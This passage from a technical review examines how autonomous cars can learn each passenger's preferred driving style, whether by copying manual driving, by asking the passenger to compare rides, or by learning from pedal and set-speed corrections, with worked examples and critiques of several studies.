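The network also learned to use the same three numbers to predict each person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The three numbers place each driver at a point in three-dimensional space, and the score rises fastest in one direction. Moving a driver's point in that direction makes the car drive more aggressively, and moving it the opposite way makes the car more cautious. Moving it at right angles changes other aspects of the driving style. Because the aggressiveness scale comes from a questionnaire, it reflects how aggressive people believe they are.

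Schrum and colleagues then recorded 24 new people, worked out each person's three numbers, and gave each of them four automated rides. One car mimicked the participant. Another was 15 points more aggressive on the questionnaire's scale, which runs from 11 to 55, and a third was 15 points more cautious. The fourth kept the participant's aggressiveness but changed other aspects of their driving. The same controllers drove all four cars, so the copy left out the participant's clumsy steering, which a replay would have included.

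The copies matched people's speed with 93.6% accuracy and their time headway with 80.2%. If the first figure means an average error of 6.4%, a copy would be off by about 4 mph at 65 mph. People in the French survey wanted the car to drive only 4 km/h (2.5 mph) slower than they would on motorways, so a developer would need a very accurate copy for a correction that small to be useful.

#### Who wanted more or less than a copy

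More than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive car, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. These figures appear to count people who rated each car above the copy of their own driving. The same person could be counted in both, so we can't add the shares together. On individual questions, 15 of the 24 participants rated the cautious car at least as competent as the copy, and nine were more comfortable in the aggressive car than in the copy.

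These results probably understate how many people would have liked some change. A shift of 15 points is about a third of the scale. Someone who wanted a car five points more cautious would reasonably have chosen the copy, which was five points off, over the cautious car, which was ten points off. Testing smaller shifts would reveal such people.

Schrum and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict which shift a person wants. The faster participants said they drove, the more trustworthy and competent they tended to rate the aggressive car relative to the copy (r = −.43 and −.44 for the copy's rating minus the aggressive car's). They note that this contradicts earlier work in which aggressive drivers wanted a more defensive car. If this result holds up, making the copy more cautious would be a mistake for some of the fastest drivers.

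Schrum and colleagues' other main finding, that conscientious people preferred a more cautious car, is less clear. The correlations do show these people favouring the cautious car over the copy. But if we read the published table the same way as for the fast drivers, conscientious people also favoured the aggressive car over the copy, while the text reports the opposite. Either the table contains a labelling error, or conscientious people liked the copy less than both alternatives. With 24 participants and many correlations, some of the results could also be due to chance, and Schrum and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

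#### When a shift is enough

The simplest correction is to copy everybody and then shift all the copies by the same amount. Whether this is better than giving everyone the same car depends on the slope between own and preferred style. If own speeds have a standard deviation s, the typical errors that remain, apart from individual taste, are:

copy plus a common shift: |1 − slope| × s

one default for everyone: |slope| × s

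The shifted copy therefore does better than the common default only if the slope is above 0.5. Suppose s is 8 km/h. With a slope of 0.7, shifted copies are typically off by 2.4 km/h and the common default by 5.6 km/h. With a slope of 0.3, the figures are reversed, and the manufacturer would do better to use the common default. The slope in the French survey was at least 0.7, but it was based on the speeds people said they drive, not on recorded speeds.

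Moving each copy partway towards a common value would work better than copying each passenger exactly or using the common value for everyone. But developers can't work out how far to move it from manual driving data alone, because those data don't show how much passengers' preferences vary with their own driving.

Applying the same shift to everyone also fails if people want changes in opposite directions, as the participants in the MAVERIC study apparently did, because it would help some of them and make the ride worse for others. Each person then needs their own shift, and the copy of their driving only has to be a convenient starting point.

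Adjusting aggressiveness for each passenger may not be enough. In MAVERIC, this adjustment changed speed and the number of lane changes, but not the minimum distance to the car ahead or the share of time in the left lane. A passenger who wanted to keep her own speed but leave a longer gap would have to change a different aspect of the driving style.

Schrum and colleagues leave the size of the shift to future work, in which they hope to predict it from personality and other characteristics. Wang and colleagues instead let the passenger give instructions such as "I'm in a rush", which change how the system weighs safety, efficiency and comfort. It is easier for a passenger to say that a ride is too fast than to say how fast it should be, so a developer might start with a copy of the passenger's driving, change it slightly, and ask the passenger which version was better.

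## Learning from comparisons between rides

A system can repeatedly ask a passenger which of two rides was better and infer from the answers how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the gap to the car ahead, speed and smoothness. The car then drives in the way that scores highest on those weights. Basu turned to this method after the 2017 simulator study because it doesn't require people to demonstrate the style they want.

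The score of a ride is usually a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

People don't always choose the ride that scores higher for them. They may overlook something, or the two rides may be nearly as good as each other. The logistic choice formula allows for this:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

The number β describes how consistent the person's choices are. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the ride with the higher score.

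Suppose ride A keeps a headway of 2.0 s at 110 km/h, while ride B keeps 1.0 s at 120 km/h and is equally smooth. The car considers two equally likely hypotheses about its passenger, and β is 1:

| | Weight per second of headway | Weight per 10 km/h | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is cautious | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| She is in a hurry | 0.6 | 1.45 | −0.85 | 0.3 |

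She chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is cautious is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If she had chosen B, the probability of the cautious hypothesis would have fallen to 0.22. Two more answers that favour this hypothesis as strongly as her first answer did would raise it to 0.95. The questions would have to compare different pairs of rides, because repeating the same question would mostly produce the same answer. A real system does this calculation for thousands of possible sets of weights at once.

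### Choosing which rides to show

A choice between two rides provides at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half the possibilities. The question in the example provides only 0.19 bits on average, because either type of passenger might choose either ride. If A had been better in every respect, both types would usually have chosen it, and the choice would have provided even less information.

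Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a way to pick better questions. They avoided demonstrations for a different reason from Basu's: people may find some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, hard to perform. Their system creates pairs of rides that a car could physically drive and chooses the pair whose answer should most narrow the range of possible weights.

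In the example, the two hypotheses start with a volume of 0.5 each. If the passenger chooses A, the hypotheses keep volumes of 0.40 and 0.15, so her answer removes 0.45. Choosing B would remove 0.55. Weighting these amounts by the probability of each answer gives an expected removal of 0.495.

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found the right weights faster this way than with methods that did not select their questions or did not create new rides for those questions. They also tried the system with real people.

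However, a question can remove volume without teaching the system anything. If the two rides are identical, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses and removes a volume of exactly 0.5, so the question scores higher than the useful one in the example. A system that measures information in bits avoids this problem because it gives a question about identical rides a value of zero. Systems that use volume can exclude identical rides, but may still favour pairs that passengers find hard to tell apart.

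### Asking for the reason as well

Basu tried to get more out of each question by asking a follow-up: which feature was most responsible for the choice? She assumed that people tend to name a feature if it matters to them and differs a lot between the rides:

P(naming a feature) ∝ exp(β × weight of the feature × size of the difference)

In the example, a cautious passenger would name the gap with probability 0.8 and a hurried one with probability 0.3. If the passenger chooses A and names the gap, the probability that she is cautious rises to 0.88.

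This is probably too confident. Both types of passenger like speed, and A was the slower ride, so anyone who chose A on its merits must have chosen it for the gap. Naming the gap as the reason mostly repeats the first answer, but the calculation counts it as separate evidence. The follow-up is more useful when both features favour the same ride, because the choice alone then doesn't show the reason. Basu mentions that the model could instead make the reason depend on the choice, but she kept the simpler version.

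She tested the method with ten students, who watched simulated rides from above. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the follow-up question, which they could skip if they were unsure. The system learned one set of weights from each series. In ten new scenes, the students then compared a ride based on the plain comparisons with one based on the comparisons with reasons, and chose the latter 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and as a car they would like to ride in.

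With only ten people, the 74% is uncertain. If choices by the same person correlate at .2, the true share could be from about 57% to 91%. The comparison also favoured the follow-up questions, because 20 questions with reasons produce up to 40 answers and take longer than 20 questions without them. Giving both methods the same time would have been fairer.

More importantly for personalisation, both rides came from the student's own answers. The students didn't compare either ride with a copy of their own driving or with a single default for everybody. The result is early evidence about how to ask questions, but it doesn't establish that the answers produce a better ride than simpler methods would.

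An unexpected result from a pilot with a few people may matter more. Their choices between rides were much more consistent when the follow-up question was included, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. If two rides' scores differ by 0.5, people would choose the higher-scoring one 94% of the time instead of 69%. This may be partly because the system showed different pairs when it was going to ask for a reason, and the rides in those pairs differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare. The students in the main study also said the follow-up questions helped them compare rides, rating this 6.3 out of 7.

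Letting people say "I don't know" to the follow-up also helped in simulations. After 40 questions, the system assigned a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones, compared with 0.6 when simulated passengers had to give a reason. But the probability fell to 0.23 when Basu programmed the system to expect "I don't know" answers. She suspects the volume measure caused the drop, which seems plausible given how it treats identical rides.

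#### When the same person wants different things

A passenger may let one car merge, get stuck behind it, and then want to block the next one. A system that assumes fixed weights treats the second choice as an error. So Basu also developed longer questions for people whose preferences change during a drive. The passenger watches an opening scene, chooses between two continuations, and then between two continuations of the ride they picked. The system learns two sets of weights and what makes the passenger switch between them.

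The system needed a lot of data. In simulations with perfectly consistent passengers, one of the two sets of weights was still noticeably off after 600 questions. In a study with ten real people, most gave high ratings to the rides the system had learned for them and lower ratings to altered versions. But the two sets of weights hardly differed for any individual, so the study provides little evidence that people switch between distinct styles.

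The ten people's weights were very similar for speed and for keeping away from other cars, but differed more for position on the road. If that is right, a common default might work well for speed and distance from other cars. However, the system started everyone from the same estimate, based on 50 earlier questions, so some of the similarity may be left over from that starting point.

### Starting from how people drive

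Manual driving data can speed up learning from comparisons even if passengers don't want the vehicle to copy their own driving. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining demonstrations with comparisons for robots in general. It argues that good demonstrations are hard to get, while comparisons alone are a very slow way to learn many weights.

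*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to cars. Its planner balances travel time against five sources of discomfort: acceleration, braking, cornering force, lengthwise jerk and sideways jerk. Each has a weight that can be tuned to the passenger.

The system tunes the weights by **preferential Bayesian optimisation**. It estimates how much the passenger would like each combination of weights, and how uncertain each estimate is, assuming that similar combinations are liked about equally. It then drives with two combinations, asks the passenger which was better, and updates its estimates. It chooses the next pair so that the better of the two rides is likely to be very good, and therefore spends less time on rides that would be informative but unpleasant.

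Theiner and colleagues found that tuning more than three weights this way took an impractical number of rides. They therefore gave the system initial data from recordings of people driving. Experienced drivers had driven 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track, with instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. The researchers used four of the five recorded styles to build a virtual passenger who prefers the driving that most resembles theirs. It supplied 243 comparisons before the first question to a real passenger. The system treats these answers as less reliable than a real passenger's, so that the real passenger can overrule them.

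Without the head start, the system needed about 60 questions to find a style as good as the one it otherwise found with the first question. Each question takes two laps, so that is 288 km of driving. The head start also avoided most of the extreme rides, such as those with excessive speed or hard braking in the middle of a curve.

The researchers also simulated the passenger, using the fifth recorded style, and assumed that this passenger always prefers the ride closest to that style. The test therefore assumes that passengers want a car to drive the way some person drove by hand. If a real passenger wanted a gentler ride than any of the drivers had demonstrated, the head start from the 243 simulated answers would help less. It might even slow learning at first, because those answers could outweigh the passenger's first few. The simulation also left out passengers' mistakes and fatigue.

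The approach could still work well if the comparisons started from a prediction of what the passenger wants. Suppose researchers had already used data from other passengers to fit the line relating own driving style to preferred style. They could record how a new owner drives, use the line's offset and slope to predict that person's preference, and start the comparisons there. They would then only need the comparisons to learn how the person's preference differs from the prediction. If the prediction halved the plausible range of each of five weights, it would provide five bits of information, as much as about 26 questions like the one in the example.

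### Driving data under the name of preferences

*Drive My Way* takes its "preferences" from recorded driving, not from comparisons or ratings. Wang and colleagues use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into driving commands. They gave each driver a questionnaire about their background, driving experience and typical trips, and trained the system to match the answers to the recordings.

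During training, the model generates four possible actions for a situation and learns to favour those that score better than the others. This resembles asking which ride is better, but the scores come from a formula that rewards similarity to the driver.

Ten evaluators rated how closely the car's driving matched the drivers' recordings. Average ratings for ten drivers ranged from 7.0 to 8.7 out of 10. When the researchers tested an older method on four of these drivers, it scored between 3.5 and 6.2. The system also did well for people whose driving it had not been trained on, using only their written profiles.

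Instructions such as "I'm in a rush" come closer to a passenger's wishes, but the system doesn't learn from passengers how they want it to respond. A language model proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort for each instruction, and experts revised them. Five evaluators then rated, among other things, how well video clips matched the instructions. Two passengers in a rush may want to go faster by quite different amounts, and the system can't detect this difference.

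Wang and colleagues could keep much of their training method but use passengers' real preferences. Since passengers couldn't judge every set of four actions, they could compare a few dozen rides instead. A model of their choices could then replace the formula that rewards similarity.

### How many questions, and about what?

Even a well-chosen series of questions takes time. Five weights with five possible levels each give 3,125 combinations, so a car would need at least 12 perfectly reliable answers to identify one. At 0.19 bits per answer, it would need about 60. If each question consists of two 20-second clips and a few seconds to answer, 60 questions would take around 45 minutes. Many owners would probably give up sooner, although a car could spread the questions over several weeks.

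Real rides would take longer than simulated ones and be harder to compare. A simulator can repeat the same cut-in on both rides, but on a road the traffic will be different the second time, and a passenger might prefer the second ride because nobody cut in.

Clips are quicker, but viewers can't feel the car brake or turn. They may be able to judge a gap or a lane change from above, but they can hardly tell whether braking is pleasant. Basu's features covered speed, distance to other cars, position and direction on the road, and a preference for the right-hand lane, but not acceleration or jerk. Theiner's planner, by contrast, has weights for acceleration and jerk but none for the gap to other cars.

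The system can draw the wrong conclusion if its list of ride features is incomplete. Suppose the faster rides on offer also brake harder, and a passenger rejects them because of the braking. If braking isn't on the list, the system will infer that she wants to go slower, and more questions of the same kind will make it more confident.

The way a feature is defined also limits which preferences the system can learn. Basu's speed feature is highest at a fixed top speed, so on an empty road, anyone who gives speed a positive weight would get about the same speed, even if one person prefers 110 km/h and another 130. To learn that difference, the system would need a preferred speed for each person as well as a weight.

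The answers also depend on which rides the system offers. The logistic formula uses only the difference between the two rides' scores, so a slight preference between two terrible rides looks the same as a slight preference between two excellent ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding the options "about equal" and "I wouldn't want either". The second shows that the system hasn't found an acceptable style yet.

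It is also unclear whether people would stay happy with the style they chose in a short comparison if they rode with it every day. Someone who watches each once may prefer brisk overtaking to a long wait behind a truck, but find such overtaking tiring on a commute. The students in Basu's study judged short simulated scenes, so their choices can't show whether they would like the same style in daily use.

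Researchers could test this method by having commuters use three driving styles for several weeks each, without telling them which is which: one learned from their comparisons between rides, one copied from their own driving, and a common default. If commuters liked the learned style no more than the default, answering the comparison questions would not have been worth their time. If they preferred it to both of the others, that would be the first good evidence that asking people to compare rides produces a car they want to keep using.

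## Learning from corrections while the car is driving

Comparing rides takes up people's time, but drivers already correct assistance systems many times on an ordinary trip, and a car could learn from each press of a pedal. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* applies this idea to 140 times when one driver pressed the accelerator while using cruise control on public roads. The model learns to predict how this driver will accelerate, and the main test is how closely the prediction matches what the driver did. The model therefore still imitates the driver, although it learns from moments when cruise control was on.

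In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio, Hartmann and colleagues, from Porsche and three universities, describe a system that starts from Porsche's standard speed control and moves it towards what the driver does when correcting it. They decided against copying manual driving because studies disagree about whether people want their own style or a more defensive one.

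The standard system is Level 1 automation, so it controls the speed while the driver steers. It takes speed limits and bends from a map and never exceeds the limit. It speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher limit and slows down early enough to reach a lower limit exactly at the sign.

### What commuters corrected

The learning system builds on *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), a road study that recorded 17 Porsche employees using the standard system on their commutes for about a week each. The drivers covered 4,334 km and explained each correction aloud after making it. On average, they corrected the system every 1.7 minutes. With each driver counted equally, 54% of corrections came from personal preference. Another 28% came from situations the system doesn't handle, such as red lights, and 12% from errors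 in the map or sensor data.

In Schwager's dissertation, drivers who made more corrections were less satisfied. For corrections based on preference, the rank correlation with satisfaction was −.59 (p = .012), though with 17 people the true value could be anywhere from about −.14 to −.84. For corrections in situations the system doesn't handle, the correlation was −.32 and not significant. Schwager suggests that drivers forgive limits they know about, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. We also don't know whether fewer corrections would make anyone happier, because demanding drivers may both correct more and give lower ratings.

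Each driver was fairly consistent at any given place. Schwager examined 1,185 pairs of a driver and a place, where the driver had passed the place at least three times with a chance to intervene. In 29% of the pairs, the driver corrected the system on at least two thirds of the passes, and in 59%, on no more than a quarter. Only 12% fell in between, compared with the roughly 40% expected if people had made corrections at random at the overall rate of about one pass in three.

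The same drivers' corrections were much less consistent across similar places. Someone might correct the speed in two particular bends every day but not in others. Schwager therefore proposes changing the speed only at those places, rather than giving each driver a general rule for bends. But a driver's taste may be more uniform than the corrections suggest. Someone who likes to take every bend at 60 km/h would correct the car in a bend it takes at 50, but not in one it takes at 58.

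#### More speed than the system offered

Drivers made about 86% of the preference corrections to go faster, by pressing the accelerator or raising the set speed. They made 12% to go slower, by braking or lowering the set speed. The controls could explain part of this imbalance, because the system resumes by itself after drivers press the accelerator but stays off after they brake. But the controls can't explain most of it, because drivers could lower the set speed as easily as raise it, and they raised it about eight times as often.

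These requests suggest that not everyone wants a cautious car. But the people who made them may still want the car to drive more cautiously than they do. For example, someone who drives at 110 km/h where the limit is 100, but wants the car to do 105, has to ask this system for more speed. The road study did not compare drivers' corrections with how they drive by hand, so we can't tell how many were like this.

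Steering with other traffic behind them may also have influenced the commuters' corrections. Many said the system made them feel like an obstacle, which a passenger might mind less. Nearly all corrections at roundabouts were requests for more speed, but in turns drivers pressed the brake about as often as the accelerator.

The study provides little evidence about following distance, where the earlier evidence for extra caution is fairly good. Less than 2% of corrections adjusted the gap to the car ahead, but drivers could choose a gap setting beforehand, and the researchers did not count changes to that setting.

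### From a pedal press to a new speed

A correction only roughly matches how the driver wants the car to drive. It starts late, because the driver first has to notice the problem and react. It may also be too strong, because an annoyed driver tends to press the pedal harder than necessary. The learning system is designed to compensate for both.

It first stretches the correction backwards along the road:

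new position = old position − 0.5 × (end of correction − old position)

Suppose the system is holding 50 km/h, and a driver presses the accelerator from 100 m to 140 m along a road. The start of this stretch moves back to 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80 m, the middle moves from 120 m to 110 m, and the end stays at 140 m. The start can move back by at most the distance driven in three seconds, about 42 m at this speed, and by less near sharp bends.

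This allows only roughly for reaction time, because the shift depends on how long the driver holds the pedal. If the same driver had held it for 80 m, the start would have moved back by 40 m instead of 20 m, even though her reaction would have been no slower. The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 by inspecting recorded corrections.

The system then joins the stretched correction to the car's actual speed at the new starting point. In this example nothing changes, because the car was doing 50 km/h at both 80 m and 100 m. If it had been slowing down, from 54 km/h at 80 m to 50 km/h at 100 m, the stretched correction would start 4 km/h too low. To remove this jump, the system would add 4 km/h at the start of the correction, 2 km/h halfway along and nothing at the end.

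The system then averages the result with its own planned speed at each point. Where it planned 50 km/h and the driver reached 60, the new plan is 55. Finally, it smooths the whole profile with a standard filter and uses it on the next drive. If the driver again asks for 60, the plan rises further:

| Drive | Planned speed | Driver's speed | Plan for the next drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 km/h | 60 km/h | 55 km/h |
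| Second | 55 km/h | 60 km/h | 57.5 km/h |
| Third | 57.5 km/h | 60 km/h | 58.75 km/h |

After one drive, the system can't distinguish a driver who wanted 60 km/h from one who wanted 55 and overshot. The second drive helps, because a driver who wanted 55 will now leave the pedal alone. A driver who wanted 60 will correct the car again, and each correction halves the gap between the car's speed and the speed she wants, until the gap is too small to bother with. If she tolerates a difference of up to 3 km/h, the car stays at 57.5 km/h, which is 2.5 km/h too slow for her.

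The system treats changes to the set speed differently and adopts them in full. If the driver makes the change within four seconds of entering a stretch of road with a new speed limit, it applies to that whole stretch. The researchers assume that people choose a set speed more deliberately than they press a pedal.

### Forty-three people in a simulator

To test the system, the researchers recruited Porsche employees who regularly used driver assistance. Of the 46 who took part, two felt unwell and one had technical problems, leaving 43. The simulator had a moving platform and showed 4.5 km of winding country road with no other traffic. A steering aid kept the car in its lane so people could concentrate on speed.

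After two practice drives, everyone made three drives with the standard system. They could correct it on the first two but not on the third, after which they rated it. The learning system began with the corrections from the second of these drives. Participants again made two drives with corrections and one without, and the system updated its speeds after each drive they corrected.

Satisfaction is out of 5, and the percentages are the average share of driving time during which a correction was in force:

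| | Standard | Learning | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.27 | t(42) = 4.60 | .00004 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds | 3.06 | 4.14 | W = 45 | < .00001 |
| Any correction | 54.7% | 23.0% | W = 1 | < .00001 |
| Pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% | t(42) = 6.42 | < .00001 |
| Set-speed correction | 39.8% | 12.4% | W = 24 | < .00001 |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the learning system's speeds, and three preferred the standard ones. For general satisfaction, 34 rated the learning system higher, six rated it lower and three gave both the same score. To calculate W, the test ranks the changes by size and adds up the ranks of those in the less common direction. A W of 1 means that 42 of the 43 participants spent less time correcting the learning system.

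The drop in set-speed corrections is partly a result of how the researchers counted them. With the standard system, drivers had to raise the set speed again on every drive, and each time counted as a correction. The learning system stored the change, so the researchers counted only new ones. Drivers still seldom reversed the stored changes, but a car that only stored set speeds by location might have produced a similar drop. The drop in pedal corrections is better evidence for the algorithm.

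Everyone also tried the standard system first, so they had more practice by the time they rated the learning one. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that the learning system needed corrections to start from. They also told participants that the systems adapt to drivers' preferences in some way. The standard system didn't, so people may have marked it down for ignoring their corrections.

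People preferred the learned speeds to strict obedience to the limit, but the comparison doesn't show that they needed their *own* learned speeds. Eleven participants complained that the standard system kept too rigidly to the limit or changed speed abruptly at new limits. A single profile that drove slightly faster and changed speed more gently might have pleased most of them. As in Sun's study, a ride based on somebody else's driving would have tested this. The researchers didn't include a copy of each person's manual driving either, so we can't tell whether their method is better than copying, which they rejected.

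The study does have an advantage over the motorway demonstrations, because participants experienced the result of their own input before judging it.

#### What participants disliked

Twelve people complained that the learning system gave no explanation for its behavior, which was the most common complaint about it. The display might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Eight people wanted an icon or a message for such cases. Several said the lack of explanation was the main reason they rated the standard system higher overall, even though they preferred the learning system's speeds.

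Five people found the ride not smooth enough. They had tended to correct the system abruptly and not always at the same places, and it had learned some of these habits. Four had made corrections by accident, for example by pushing the lever the wrong way, and found it hard to make the system unlearn them.

Schwager's full design would filter out accidental corrections by learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place. It would also separate preferences from reactions to traffic. The simulator study did not need this second filter because the road was empty, but on real roads the filter could make a car learn to speed up more readily than to slow down. Schwager trained a model on the commuters' data to do the sorting. It recognised over 90% of each type of preference correction made with the accelerator, but only 50% to 75% of each type made with the brake, because it often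 misclassified a wish to go slower as a reaction to other vehicles.

### When nobody touches the pedals

A correction shows where the driver was dissatisfied and whether the car was too fast or too slow, but it is weaker evidence of the exact speed the driver wanted. The absence of a correction shows even less. Of the 17 commuters, 13 said they were satisfied with the system when they weren't correcting it, but some said they ignored small or brief annoyances. One driver with a long commute grew tired of intervening and put up with the car's behaviour. Another sometimes felt that correcting the car was pointless because it would drive the same way next time. Commuters also made fewer corrections on their first drive than on later ones.

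A developer who judges a system only by how rarely people correct it could therefore think it is working well when people have merely resigned themselves to how it drives. Satisfaction and corrections were less clearly related in the simulator than on the road. In the simulator, people who intervened less tended to be more satisfied, but the relationship was not significant for general satisfaction (p = .096) or for satisfaction with the speeds (p = .060).

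In both studies, people were also supervising the car and could overrule it at once. Someone pressing the accelerator is briefly driving again, and may choose a speed that feels too fast when the car later reaches it on its own. The last simulator drive partly addresses this worry, because people made no corrections and still liked the learned speeds. But they had agreed not to intervene for only a few minutes on an empty simulated road, which is different from giving up control of a real car.

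Passengers in a car without pedals need another way to correct its driving. *Maneuver and Parameter Interventions in Automated Driving to Enhance User Satisfaction* (2023) considers letting users choose manoeuvres or change driving parameters. A simpler option would be two buttons, one for "faster" and one for "slower". A button press doesn't give the car a specific speed to average with its own, so the car would have to make a small change, perhaps 3 km/h, and check whether the passenger presses again. The car would learn more slowly than it would from a pedal, but the passenger would judge each new speed without driving.
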